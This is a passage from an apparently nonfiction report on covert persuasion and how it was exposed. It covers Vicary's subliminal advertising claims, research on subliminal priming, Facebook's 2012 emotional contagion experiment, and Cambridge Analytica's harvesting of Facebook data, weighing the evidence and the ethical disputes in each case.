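Vicary tried to answer the doubters by demonstrating his machine, which sometimes broke down. In January 1958 he took it to Washington and showed members of Congress and the FCC's chairman a few minutes of film with "Eat Popcorn" flashed over it. One senator joked that he thought he wanted a hot dog. An FCC commissioner later said, "I refuse to get excited about it—I don't think it works."

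By then Vicary was making much smaller claims. In November he had said that the messages could reach only psychologically receptive viewers. In Washington he called the technique "a very weak persuader", according to Elliston's *The Subliminal Scares*. He needed regulators to see the technique as harmless, but advertisers would pay for it only if it was powerful.

The most damaging test, if it happened as described, came after Henry Link, the president of the Psychological Corporation, challenged Vicary to repeat the experiment under controlled conditions, supervised by an independent research firm. Sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola didn't change. Pratkanis takes this from a single article published in 1984, a quarter of a century later, so the story is less certain than its frequent retelling suggests.

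Television Digest (1958) described a different failure. In February 1958, about 300 broadcasters and advertising men at a conference in San Francisco watched a half-hour demonstration that contained repeated hidden messages for Coca-Cola, then had to guess the product. Chrysler and Wrigley's gum were the most common guesses, and nobody named Coca-Cola. Thirty-two people said they felt thirsty, but 52 felt anxious, 74 felt like walking and 13 felt like dancing. A salesman could have made the demonstration sound like a modest success by reporting only the 32 thirsty people.

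### "Phone Now"

The Canadian Broadcasting Corporation ran the best-known public test in 1958. During *Close-Up*, a popular Sunday-night television programme, it flashed the words "Phone Now" 352 times. Telephone use didn't rise during the broadcast, and nobody called the station. The broadcaster then asked viewers to guess the message. Close to 500 wrote in, and none got it right. Almost half said the programme had made them hungry or thirsty.

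(Vokey, in *Subliminal Messages*, gives the wording as "Call Now". He cites Pratkanis, who has "Phone Now" and cites a 1958 report with those words in its title, so "Phone Now" is probably right.)

The test didn't exactly repeat Vicary's. American television showed each half-frame for 1/30 of a second, and FCC engineers doubted that a station could transmit a flash as short as his. Vicary said he had a way around the problem but wouldn't describe it. The test could also have missed a very small effect, but it is strong evidence against one large enough to raise popcorn sales by more than half.

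Many of the letter writers had presumably heard about the popcorn and Coca-Cola, and they seem to have guessed that this message was about food or drink too. That guess would have given them a reason to notice whether they were hungry. Some may really have been hungry, as people often are on a Sunday evening, but an instruction to use the telephone is a poor explanation for their hunger. The letters also came only from viewers who cared enough to write, so "almost half" can't be applied to the whole audience.

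If the hidden message had been "Eat Now", the same letters would have looked like strong evidence that it worked. People's own reports are poor evidence of hidden influence because they depend on what people think somebody is trying to do to them.

Pratkanis and his colleagues later showed this under much better conditions. In 1990 they recruited people who were keen on subliminal self-help tapes, which played classical music over inaudible messages that were supposed to improve either self-esteem or memory. The researchers tested everyone on both, then handed out the tapes at random, half of them labeled as the other kind. After five weeks of daily listening, neither tape had improved what it was supposed to improve. But people were more likely to believe they had improved in whichever area the label named, regardless of which tape they had heard.

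*Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes* (Greenwald, Spangenberg and colleagues, 1991) reports all three of the team's experiments of this kind, which involved 237 people in total. Even combined, the results showed none of the effects the manufacturers promised.

### What Vicary admitted

According to later accounts, Vicary told the trade paper *Advertising Age* in 1962 that his company had done no research beyond what it needed to file for a patent, and that he had only a small amount of data, "too small to be meaningful", which he shouldn't have used for promotion. Many of these accounts say he confessed to making the whole thing up, but the words they quote from him are more guarded.

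Pratkanis says Vicary announced in the interview that the study was "a fabrication" meant to win customers for a failing business, but the passage he quotes doesn't say so. Vokey, relying on Pratkanis, goes further and says the study apparently never happened. *Of Sex and Ice Cubes*, from the American advertising agencies' trade association (the 4A's), also says Vicary admitted that he fabricated the results. *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?* (Ornes, 2008) reports only the admission about too little data. Vicary may have said something blunter elsewhere in the interview. In the quoted words, he admitted that he had no research to support his claims. That is enough to discredit a six-week study of 45,699 people, but it leaves open whether he ever ran a smaller test.

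It is still unclear whether anything took place in the Fort Lee cinema. The *Wall Street Journal* repeated what the company's executives said at the press conference, and 4A's says some critics doubted there had been an experiment at all. Later accounts aren't very reliable on details either. An article in B&T, an Australian advertising magazine, swaps the popcorn and Coca-Cola figures, and Rogers, a psychology student in 1957 who wrote about the affair 35 years later, says the flash lasted 1/60,000 of a second.

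Accounts also differ on a smaller point, the year of the test. Vokey dates it to 1956, while most say 1957. The press conference was certainly in September 1957, because newspapers and trade magazines covered it, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported at the time only that the story had begun "some months ago".

The admission did little to change what the public believed. A 1958 survey found that 41% of respondents had heard of subliminal advertising. By the early 1980s the figure was 81%, and more than two-thirds of those people thought it worked. When Pratkanis asked a manufacturer of self-help tapes for evidence, the man cited the popcorn study.

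### Why this case is an exception

Other people discredited Vicary's claim by looking for the effect and failing to find it, and he then more or less conceded the point. No employee of his leaked anything, and no court ordered him to open his files. The doubts began within weeks and the failed demonstrations within about five months. In the tobacco case, people who suspected the research council had to wait decades for the documents.

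Vicary was easier to catch because he had publicly claimed an effect, which a broadcaster could test without knowing anything about what went on inside his company. No experiment could have revealed who wrote the Boddewyn report on tobacco advertising. Vicary was also selling influence, so he had to boast about it, as Cambridge Analytica later did. Someone who wanted to influence people in secret would have no reason to make such claims in public.

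In a much less famous case from the same months, WTWO, a television station in Bangor, Maine, transmitted invisible messages for two months without announcing it, to see whether they had any effect. Viewers didn't notice the messages, and the station saw no reaction. The public learned of the test from a trade magazine article, *New Subliminal Era Slips In While Audience Not Looking*, in Broadcasting. The lack of an effect hadn't exposed the test, because nobody outside the station had been told to look for one.

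So Vicary's case counts only slightly against the claim that exposure depends on insiders and records. Measuring a campaign's effects can expose a persuader who exaggerates, but it isn't much help in finding a campaign that nobody has announced, especially one that doesn't work.

### What later experiments found

Psychologists did eventually find that stimuli people can't identify sometimes affect them. In a typical subliminal priming experiment, researchers flash a word or picture on a screen, cover it with a pattern to interrupt conscious processing, and check whether it changes how people respond to whatever comes next. In one early study, people shown "pencil" this way were quicker to identify "write".

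How much this proves depends on what "subliminal" means. Vokey distinguishes two thresholds. Below the subjective threshold, people feel they are just guessing, but their guesses may still be better than chance. The objective threshold is lower, and below it their guesses are no better than chance. Vokey finds no convincing evidence that stimuli below the objective threshold affect people, and he puts Vicary's flashes well below it.

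Anthony Greenwald, who had helped debunk the self-help tapes, later provided some of the better evidence for priming. The University of Washington's *UW psychologists develop first reproducible method showing subliminal messages can influence behavior* (1996) announced that his team had found the first reproducible way to show that subliminal messages affect human cognition.

Epley, Savitsky and Kachelski (1999), in *What Every Skeptic Should Know About Subliminal Persuasion*, make the strongest case that the effects can go beyond reaction times. They accept that Vicary's study was a hoax and that the tapes don't work, but argue that sceptics had gone too far. In one experiment they describe, people saw irregular polygons five times each, for a thousandth of a second each time. When later shown pairs of shapes, they couldn't tell which one they had seen before, but they preferred it 60% of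 the time, against 50% by chance. Like the Canadian letter writers, who reported an influence that wasn't there, they couldn't have accurately reported how the flashed images affected them.

There is less evidence on behaviour. Steven Neuberg showed participants either neutral words or hostile ones such as "cutthroat", too briefly to be noticed, then had them choose whether to cooperate or compete with another person. The hostile words made people who were already inclined to compete do so more, but had no effect on those inclined to cooperate. John Bargh and colleagues flashed photographs of black or white faces during a dull computer task, then told participants that the computer had lost their data and they would have to start again. Judges who didn't know which faces each participant had seen rated those shown black faces as more hostile.

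Epley and colleagues call such results intriguing but "short of extraordinary" and note that nobody had yet established how large or general the effects were. Other laboratories have since failed to reproduce some well-known priming findings from the 1990s, so the simpler effects, such as the one on preferences for shapes, seem to deserve more weight than those on hostility.

Even if all the findings were sound, it would be hard to use them to sell popcorn. The experimenters seated people at a fixed distance from a screen, removed distractions, and made sure they were looking at the right spot at the right moment, whereas cinema audiences talk, eat and look away.

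It's also unclear why an advertiser would hide the message. Messaris notes that a few studies have found weak support for subliminal advertisements, but those studies compared an advertisement containing a hidden message with the same advertisement without one, rather than with a version that stated the message openly. The closest evidence he found was an experiment on product placement in a video game, in which making the product obvious helped players remember it and didn't make them like it any less.

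## Facebook's emotional contagion experiment: disclosed in a journal

For one week in January 2012, Facebook withheld some emotional posts from the news feeds of people who didn't know they were in an experiment. Facebook wanted to see whether a happier or gloomier feed would change what people wrote. The public learned of it in June 2014, when Adam Kramer, a data scientist at Facebook, and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in the journal *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS).

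The experiment counts as covert persuasion because the researchers tried to shift people's feelings and hid the attempt from them. They weren't selling anything, though, and wanted to learn whether moods spread. Unlike the tobacco campaign and Vicary's cinema test, the experiment had a proper control group.

### How the experiment worked

An algorithm already chose which of their friends' posts Facebook users saw, and the experiment added another filter. According to Goel (2014), in *Facebook Tinkers With Users’ Emotions in News Feed Experiment, Stirring Outcry*, a typical feed at the time showed about 300 of the 1,500 items available.

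In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) used a program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, which looks for words on preset lists, to classify posts without any researcher reading them. The program labelled a post positive if it contained at least one positive word and negative if it contained at least one negative word. By this test, 46.8% of posts were positive and 22.4% were negative.

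The experiment covered 689,003 people who used Facebook in English, chosen at random by user ID. Facebook hid some positive posts from one group's feeds and some negative posts from another's. Each time someone in these groups loaded their feed, each post of the targeted kind had a set chance of being left out, between 10% and 90% depending on the user. The post might appear the next time the feed loaded, and it stayed visible on the friend's own page. Direct messages were unaffected.

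Each group had its own control group, whose members lost a similar share of posts from their feeds at random. A user who lost 10% of positive posts lost about 4.7% of the whole feed, so a matching control user also lost 4.7%. For negative posts, the figure was 2.2%. Without these controls, any change might have come from seeing fewer posts of any kind.

The experiment measured the percentage of positive and negative words in each person's own status updates that week. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted something, for a total of more than 3 million posts. Roughly one participant in ten seems to have posted nothing, so the experiment can't show how the filter affected them. The groups' emotional wording hadn't differed in the week before the experiment.

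Kramer described all this in a public Facebook post as "very minimally deprioritizing a small percentage of content" (copied to a mailing list by nettime's Winston Smith in *Facebook's Mood Study*, 2014). That is hard to reconcile with the design, in which a user at the top of the range lost 90% of positive posts each time the feed loaded, or about 42% of all the posts that would otherwise have appeared.

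### The results, and a misplaced decimal

People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse.

| Posts withheld | Words counted in users' own updates | Change (percentage points) | *t* | Printed *d* | *d* worked out from *t* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | Positive | −0.1 | −5.63 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
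| Positive | Negative | +0.04 | 2.71 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Negative | Negative | −0.07 | −5.51 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Negative | Positive | +0.06 | 2.19 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

The *t* statistic compares a difference with the amount of variation that chance alone would produce. In samples this large, chance gives a value beyond 2 in either direction about one time in twenty. For two groups of equal size, you can recover the approximate effect size from it:

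*d* ≈ 2*t* / √*df*

Here *df* is roughly the number of people in the two groups, about 310,000, and its square root is about 557. For the first row, 2 × 5.63 / 557 = 0.020, which matches the printed figure. (The researchers gave more weight to people who lost more posts, so this is only an approximation. The table also ignores the signs of *t* when it gives *d*.)

In the second row, a *t* of 2.71 implies an effect of about 0.01, ten times the printed 0.001. In the fourth row, the probability of the result arising by chance is printed as less than 0.003, but a *t* of 2.19 corresponds to about 0.03. Neither error affects the two main results. The paper's closing argument, however, relies on the incorrect figure of 0.001, in the claim that even an effect of that size would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013. The correction that PNAS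 printed in July 2014 concerned only Guillory's university affiliation.

Even the larger effects are tiny. If you picked one person at random from the group shown fewer positive posts and one from its control group, the control user would have the higher share of positive words about 50.6% of the time, assuming a bell curve. Yarkoni's *In defense of In Defense of Facebook* compares the effect to making American men a twentieth of an inch taller on average.

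The experiment had a bigger effect on how much people wrote than on their use of emotional words. People shown fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words than their controls, and those shown fewer negative posts wrote 0.3% fewer. Facebook makes money when people use the site, so this result probably mattered more to its business than the one about emotional words. Oddly, the paper reports a larger test statistic for the 0.3% drop than for the 3.3% drop, although the groups were about the same size, and it doesn't explain why.

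### What word counts can show about mood

According to the paper, the experiment led people "to experience the same emotions without their awareness". But the researchers had only the words in users' posts, and nobody asked the users how they felt or whether they had noticed anything.

Word counts make obvious mistakes. Meyer (2014), in *Everything We Know About Facebook’s Secret Mood-Manipulation Experiment*, reports an objection from John Grohol, the founder of a psychology website, that the program would count the "happy" in "I am not happy" as a positive word. The Conversation's *Facebook emotions can be ‘viral’ but aren’t very contagious* points out that the program can't recognise sarcasm either. These errors are less damaging than they sound, because random assignment should make sarcastic people about equally common in every group. The mistakes therefore mostly add noise, which makes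 a real difference harder to find.

Yarkoni's objection is harder to answer. He imagines someone who logs in to write about a great day at the beach and sees that an acquaintance's father has died. The person holds back out of tact but feels no sadder than before. Because the effect was one word in a thousand, a few such cases would be enough to produce the whole result.

Kramer and colleagues also considered whether people were simply copying their friends' wording. They argue that copying can't explain why people who saw fewer negative posts used more positive words. But tact could explain it, since someone who sees less bad news has less reason to hold back good news. The two crossover results, in which seeing less of one emotion led people to express more of the other, are also the weakest of the four. So the experiment is good evidence that the feed changed what people wrote, but much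 weaker evidence that it changed how they felt. Claims in the press that Facebook had made thousands of people sad went beyond the data.

Other research suggests that moods may spread on Facebook without any interference. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014), which Kramer co-wrote, appeared three months before the PNAS paper. It reported that rain changed the emotional content of people's posts and of their friends' posts in cities where it wasn't raining. Like the PNAS paper, it relied on expressed emotion.

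### A quiet publication and a loud weekend

PNAS received the paper in October 2013 and put it online on June 2, 2014, more than two years after the experiment. The Conversation reported that day that the researchers had removed emotional posts from people's feeds and that users agree to this kind of experiment in the terms of service. Its main complaint was that the effect was too small to be interesting. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, put out a press release on June 10, and there was still no outcry.

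On Friday, June 27, the A.V. Club published *Facebook tinkered with users' feeds for a massive psychology experiment* (Hughes, 2014), which described people "having their emotions secretly manipulated". A website called Animal had picked up the story first, according to HuffPost. On Saturday it reached Slate and The Atlantic, and anger spread quickly, according to *Facebook under fire over 'creepy' secret study* (Stebbings, 2014). Kramer apologised on Sunday. The facts had been public for 25 days, and the later articles mainly changed how people understood them.

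There is no sign that any user noticed the experiment before the paper came out. The Laboratorium's *The Facebook Emotional Manipulation Study* (2014), a list compiled by the law professor James Grimmelmann, includes well over a hundred documents and commentaries, and none is a complaint made by a participant before publication. Such a complaint would have been surprising, because people couldn't see the feed they would otherwise have had, and detecting an effect of 0.02 reliably takes roughly 40,000 people in each group. Many users also didn't know that an algorithm was choosing their posts.

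Participants couldn't find out afterwards whether they had been included. A Facebook spokesperson told the International Business Times that the company could not re-identify them even if it wanted to. This is a little puzzling, because the assignment was based on user IDs, but Facebook may no longer have had the rule it used.

In early July the journal issued an Editorial Expression of Concern, a notice that warns readers about a paper without withdrawing it. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma (2014), the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out. He added that a private company did not have to follow the US rules for research on people, and that the editors had thought the paper appropriate to publish. Retraction Watch found the notice "a bit difficult to parse". By then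 regulators in several countries were looking into the experiment, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, had complained to the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection.

### Consent and ethical review

Critics objected most to the lack of consent. The paper said that everyone had agreed to Facebook's Data Use Policy when they joined, and that this amounted to informed consent. Early reports, including Hughes's, quoted a passage in the policy allowing the company to use data for "research". But Meyer, citing a report in Forbes, writes that Facebook did not add the word until May 2012, four months after the experiment. Even a clearer policy would not have met Grimmelmann's standard for informed consent, which includes a description of the study, a warning of its risks and a way to leave without penalty.

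The experiment also received little ethical review. American universities have institutional review boards, committees that vet research on people before it begins. Susan Fiske, the Princeton psychologist who edited the paper for PNAS, had worried about the experiment until the researchers told her a board had approved it. Cornell later explained that its board had decided no review was necessary, because Facebook had run the experiment and Hancock had access only to the results.

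This account is harder to accept because the paper credits all three authors with designing the research. If Hancock helped design the experiment before there were any data, it seems strange to treat the data as somebody else's old dataset. However, Kramer wrote that he had designed the experiment himself. Yarkoni thinks the ethics depend on who had the idea and when. If the experiment began as an internal Facebook project, he sees nothing wrong with using the data later, but he would call it unethical if the researchers had arranged things to avoid a review.

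Defenders replied that feeds are always filtered and that companies run thousands of similar tests. Katherine Sledge Moore, a psychologist at Elmhurst College, told Stebbings that the study "really isn't that out of the ordinary". Yarkoni argued that a review board could legitimately have waived consent because the study was no riskier than normal Facebook use.

But Yarkoni also withdrew part of his original defence. He had assumed that most people knew companies were constantly experimenting on them, but after two days of reading comments he concluded he was wrong. This weakens the argument that the experiment was nothing new, because even if it was routine for Facebook, users can't have accepted a practice they had never heard of. *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* (Puschmann and Bozdag, 2014) reports that some Facebook users replied to Kramer's apology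 with accounts of their own depression. The tiny average effect doesn't rule out a larger effect on a few vulnerable people.

### Why Facebook published, and why it might not again

Kramer gave two reasons for the research. People commonly worried that seeing friends' good news made users feel left out, and Facebook was concerned that friends' bad news might drive users away. He admitted that the paper hadn't stated these motives clearly. It had described the experiment as a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging.

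Those are reasons to run the experiment, but they don't explain why anyone published it. The researchers most likely did so because they saw it as ordinary science. Facebook's scientists often wrote papers with academics, and Kramer once said he joined because the company's data was "the largest field study in the history of the world". The main finding was also convenient for Facebook, since it suggested that friends' happy posts cheer people up.

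Facebook had earlier announced that a banner on its site brought about 340,000 extra people to the polls in the 2010 US elections. According to New Statesman, people who hoped social networks could encourage civic engagement welcomed that experiment, although it had also influenced users who didn't know they were being tested.

The reaction in 2014 gave companies a reason not to publish such experiments. Lorrie Cranor, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told MIT Technology Review (2014) that this study differed from others in that participants hadn't explicitly consented and the results were published. Yarkoni explains that under American rules, a company's test on its users counts as research only if it is meant to produce general knowledge, so Kramer and his colleagues exposed themselves to charges of research misconduct by trying to publish. A company that ran the same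 test but did not publish the results would not face that charge.

Facebook's leaders seem to have seen the controversy partly as a publicity problem. Sheryl Sandberg, then its chief operating officer, said the research had been "poorly communicated", the Los Angeles Times (2014) reported. In October 2014 the company announced a new research policy. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* says the controversy may have helped create an ethical review process at Facebook, but also reports the argument that companies kept running such experiments and stopped talking about them. Hancock suggested telling users after an experiment and giving them someone to contact. This would have preserved the random assignment and spared users from learning about the experiment in the news.

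On July 28, 2014, a month after the backlash against Facebook, the dating site OkCupid still chose to disclose its own experiments. Its president, Christian Rudder, published a post called "We Experiment On Human Beings!" The site had told some badly matched pairs that they were a 90% match, and these pairs exchanged nearly as many messages as well-matched pairs usually did. Some academics turned to methods that didn't require interfering with anyone. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, cited the ethical concerns and studied what Twitter users saw and wrote without intervening. That avoids the problem of consent but gives up random assignment, so it's harder to tell influence from coincidence.

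### What came out without Facebook's help

The next big disclosure about Facebook's research came from an insider. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied thousands of pages of internal documents, and the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories based on them in September 2021. In one presentation, company researchers told colleagues that Instagram, which Facebook owns, made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. The research relied on teenagers' own reports and had no control group, so it is weak evidence of the effect's size.

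Haugen's documents also described an experiment much like the one in 2012. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz reported in October 2021 that a Facebook researcher had almost entirely turned off the feed's ranking algorithm for 0.05% of users in February 2018. Facebook had more than two billion users at the time, so the test would have included about a million people, more than Kramer's study. Facebook hadn't told the public about it, which fits the prediction that such experiments would continue out of public view.

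In November 2025, Reuters reported on another Facebook study, described in a newly unsealed filing by American school districts suing Meta, Facebook's parent company. According to the filing, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen ran a 2020 project called Mercury, in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The districts say that Meta then ended the work without publishing it, and that one employee compared keeping quiet to what the tobacco companies had done. The districts selected this evidence from Meta's documents.

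Meta said it had stopped the project because the method was flawed, and that people's expectations had influenced the answers. The worry about expectations is reasonable, because people who give up Facebook know they have done so and, like buyers of self-help tapes, may expect to feel better. The users in the 2012 experiment had no such expectations because nobody had told them about it.

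## Cambridge Analytica: reporters, a former employee and seized servers

Cambridge Analytica was a political consulting firm that offered to match campaign advertisements to voters' personalities. It began in December 2013 as an offshoot of SCL, a British company, and worked for Ted Cruz in the 2016 Republican primaries and then for Donald Trump. It filed for bankruptcy in May 2018, two months after newspapers reported that it had obtained the Facebook data of more than 50 million people. There is very good evidence that the firm misused this data, but only poor evidence that it changed anyone's vote. Much of the evidence about votes comes from people who sold the service or had once sold it.

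The firm was open about targeting people by personality. Alexander Nix, its chief executive, explained the technique on stage in September 2016, much as Vicary had announced his invented sales figures to the press. But a voter who saw one of the firm's advertisements couldn't tell that the firm had used a personality score to target it, or that the data for the score had come through a friend who took a survey.

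### From a paid survey to a voter file

Psychologists at Cambridge University's Psychometrics Centre had found they could estimate someone's personality from the Facebook pages that person "liked". They used the OCEAN model, which scores people on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In an example from the FTC's *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019), liking George W. Bush, rap and hip-hop, and the film *How to Lose a Guy in 10 Days* pointed to a conservative and conventional personality.

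Researchers at the centre declined to work with SCL on the terms it offered, but Aleksandr Kogan, who ran another psychology laboratory at the university, agreed. He had been working with Facebook on how people express emotions, and he already had a Facebook app for collecting research data. Facebook had long let apps collect data about users' friends as well as the users themselves. In April 2014 it barred new apps from collecting friends' data but gave existing apps another year, which made Kogan's app valuable.

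SCL signed a contract with Kogan's company in June 2014 and paid for the work, which went like this:

1. A survey firm paid about 270,000 people a few dollars each to answer questions about their personality and politics and to log in to Facebook through the app.
2. The app collected their likes, birthdates and locations, and the same details about any friends whose privacy settings allowed it. Facebook's default settings did.
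3. Kogan's program learned which likes went with which survey answers. It then predicted scores for the friends, who had answered nothing. It generally needed at least ten likes to be confident about a person.
4. Kogan matched these people to SCL's voter records by name, birthdate and location, and sent back the records with the scores attached.

At first, about half of the people taking the survey refused to give the app access to their accounts. The FTC alleged that Kogan and the firm then added a promise that the app would "NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". But it collected each person's Facebook ID, which leads to their profile.

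In *Testimony of Dr. Aleksandr Kogan* (2018), Kogan pointed out that the app's terms of service allowed his company to sell the data. He said the terms came from Christopher Wylie, who then represented SCL and presented himself as an expert in data law. But the users' friends had never seen those terms, and selling the data broke Facebook's rules regardless.

Published totals differ because they count different people. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), puts the number of app users worldwide at about 300,000. Facebook estimated that the app collected data on up to 87 million people, or about 290 for each user. The most important figure for persuasion is about 30 million, the number of American voters whose records Kogan and SCL matched. SCL added these voters' data to a larger database and used it to predict other things, such as whether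 someone leaned Republican. It could then pick out groups of similar people to target with political advertisements.

(Kogan says that "thisisyourdigitallife", the name most reports give the app, belonged to a later version that only a few hundred people used and that supplied nothing to SCL.)

### A story that Facebook confirmed in private

On December 11, 2015, the *Guardian* reported that Cruz was using a firm that had harvested data on millions of "unwitting Facebook users". The article named Kogan and said he had obtained data from tens of millions of people, so it contained the core of the later scandal.

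Few people were shocked. The same day, Leswing (2015), in *Ted Cruz’s Secret Weapon*, covered it as a story about campaign technique. Mother Jones' *Don’t Blame Ted Cruz for Facebook’s Sins* (2015) called this kind of psychological profiling "practically old hat". Kogan disputed the numbers. According to The Intercept, he told the *Guardian* that his surveys on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, had gathered no more than "a couple of thousand responses" for any one client. That may have been technically true, because another company, Qualtrics, had recruited people for the big survey.

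Facebook could have resolved the matter within days. The fullest account of what it knew comes from a complaint by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2019), which regulates financial markets. The law firm Haynes Boone notes that Facebook paid $100 million to settle the SEC's allegations without admitting or denying them.

According to the SEC, a Facebook employee contacted Kogan and Cambridge Analytica on the day the article appeared. Both soon confirmed that Kogan had passed on personality scores based on Facebook data. The employee concluded that this broke Facebook's rules and told them to delete the scores. In June 2016 Kogan admitted that he had also handed over underlying data on about 30 million people. More than 30 Facebook employees eventually learned that he had broken the rules, but the company didn't tell the public. In March 2017 it told reporters that its investigation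 had found nothing "that suggests wrongdoing".

Some Facebook employees were suspicious of Cambridge Analytica before the *Guardian* was. In September 2015, members of Facebook's political advertising group, who had called the company "sketchy (to say the least)", asked for an investigation into whether it was collecting user data without permission.

In April 2017 Nix signed a certificate stating that SCL had permanently destroyed all the data from the app. British investigators later found that staff had made real attempts to delete it. The staff had searched the servers in early 2016, and around the time Nix signed, they ran scripts to delete more data, including a database called "kogan_import". But they were confused about how well the deletion had worked, and Kogan had already shared data with others, including a company that Wylie owned.

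### March 2018

The ICO had been investigating the political use of personal data since May 2017. In February 2018 Wylie, who had by then left SCL, gave it evidence. He also took his story and documents to the *New York Times* and the *Observer*, the *Guardian*'s Sunday sister paper.

The *Observer* asked Facebook for comment. Four days later, on the evening of Friday, March 16, Facebook suspended Cambridge Analytica and SCL, according to *Cambridge Analytica and Facebook* (2018). Facebook also suspended Wylie's account and acknowledged for the first time that it had known about the data since 2015. Morris (2018) remarked the next morning that the announcement seemed timed to pre-empt the newspapers.

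Within days, the British broadcaster Channel 4 showed film from an undercover investigation. In it, Nix, who thought he was talking to a possible client, boasted that the firm was willing to use bribes, blackmail and honey traps to swing an election (Clarke, 2020, *How the Cambridge Analytica scandal unravelled*). He also claimed that the firm had run all of Trump's digital campaign. The film is much better evidence of what Nix would say to win business than of what the firm had done.

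The regulator took longer to get in. The ICO's *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018) explains that the regulator demanded access on March 7 and the company missed the deadline. A court granted a warrant on March 23, and officers searched the premises from 8 p.m. until 3 a.m. Some of the servers they seized had been disconnected from the company's systems, and an inspection on the terms the company had offered would have missed them.

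Brittany Kaiser, the firm's former business development director, told a committee of British MPs in April that the firm had used other surveys besides Kogan's and that the true number of people affected was probably well above 87 million. The ICO later found that in 2015 SCL had discussed building its own version of Kogan's survey, but the ICO didn't report finding a finished one.

In January 2017 David Carroll, an American academic, had used British data protection law to ask the firm for everything it held on him, without an insider's help. The company at first denied that he had any right to ask, and SCL was later fined £18,000 for failing to comply with an order to answer properly. Carroll's legal right to his own data gave him an option that the people in Facebook's mood experiment didn't have, but he could use it only because he already knew which company to ask.

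### Why the second story was so much bigger

The *Guardian* reported the main facts about the misuse of data 27 months before Wylie's disclosures, so the ICO's retrospective, *Cambridge Analytica raids*, isn't quite right to credit him with sharing information about it first.

Trump's victory is part of the explanation. In 2015 the story was about one of several candidates for a party's nomination, but by 2018 it seemed to explain how a president had won. In *Written Testimony of Eitan Hersh* (2018), Hersh, a political scientist who studies campaign data, told the US Senate that people always want to know why the winning campaign won, and that its newest technology makes a good story even when the story is false.

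But the election can't be the whole explanation. *The Intercept* wrote about Kogan's data collection in March 2017, when Trump was already president, and that didn't cause a comparable scandal either. A Cambridge Analytica spokesperson told its reporter, "We do not do any work with Facebook likes", and Facebook provided its statement that it had found no wrongdoing, so readers had little reason to think the matter was urgent.

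In 2018 those denials collapsed. Wylie had worked on the project and had documents to support his account, and Facebook admitted the central fact before the newspapers published. What Nix said on hidden camera then made it difficult to see the firm as an ordinary but careless consultancy. It's hard to say how much each of these contributed, because all three came within about a week.

Investors reacted to the confirmation as if the information were new to them. Facebook's share price fell 6.8%, from $185.09 to $172.56, on the first day of trading after the announcement (the SEC's complaint gives the drop as five percent). By the end of the week it had fallen almost 14%. Facebook had held the information since December 2015. If it had published what Kogan and the firm told it then, the public might not have needed Wylie to reveal it.

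### What the seized servers held

Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, sent Parliament her final account in October 2020. Her investigators had examined 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and over 300,000 documents, as well as statements from former employees. Some of the devices were encrypted or damaged, and several senior figures refused to be interviewed.

SCL's marketing claimed "over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans". Denham thought this might be an exaggeration, and a partial list of its datasets from September 2015 suggests why:

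| Data | Data points per person | People covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voter files | about 50 | 160 million |
| Consumer data from Acxiom and Infogroup | about 500 | 160 million |
| Consumer data from DataTrust | 3,000 | 100 million |
| Facebook likes | 570 | 30 million |
| Psychological profiles | 10 | 30 million |

Someone who appeared in all of these would have had about 4,100 data points, but most Americans can't have appeared in all of them. Nearly three-quarters of those data points were ordinary consumer data from a single supplier, and ten came from the psychological profiles that made the firm famous.

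SCL's methods were ordinary too, and Denham saw nothing proprietary in them. Its analysts mostly downloaded free, widely used software and tried different models to see which predicted best. She also thought the predictions were probably much less accurate for new people than for those whose data had been used to build the models. Internal messages showed that some staff doubted the predictions and worried about the gap between what the company did and what its leaders said in public.

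Denham found that SCL and Cambridge Analytica had not been involved in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, beyond some early enquiries about data from the UK Independence Party (UKIP). An annex describes "a limited amount of work" for the campaign group Leave.EU, analysing UKIP membership data, which seems to go slightly further than an enquiry. She concluded that Kogan's data could not have been used in the referendum because the data he gave SCL was about American voters. AggregateIQ, a Canadian company with very close ties to SCL, placed advertisements for Vote Leave, the main campaign for leaving. But it used data that Vote Leave had supplied, and investigators found no evidence that the different campaigns had shared data.

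Denham suspected that US campaigns had used some of Kogan's data or models in 2016, but she couldn't tell from the digital evidence whether any particular campaign had used them, or which parts. Nobody can measure the effect on voters, even in hindsight, without knowing who saw an advertisement because of a personality score.

### Could the targeting have worked?

When Hersh testified, he knew of no experiment on Cambridge Analytica's targeting published by the firm or by Facebook. He added that Trump's victory didn't show whether the targeting worked, because so much else happened in the campaign. Cruz had also hired the firm, and he lost.

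To change a vote this way, the firm would have needed to predict someone's personality, know what kind of message suited that personality, and persuade them. The predictions seem to have been poor. Kogan told senators that the predictions were right about all five traits for 1% of people and wrong about all five for about 6%, according to Courthouse News' *Cambridge Analytica Quiz Designer Apologizes For Data Mining Role*.

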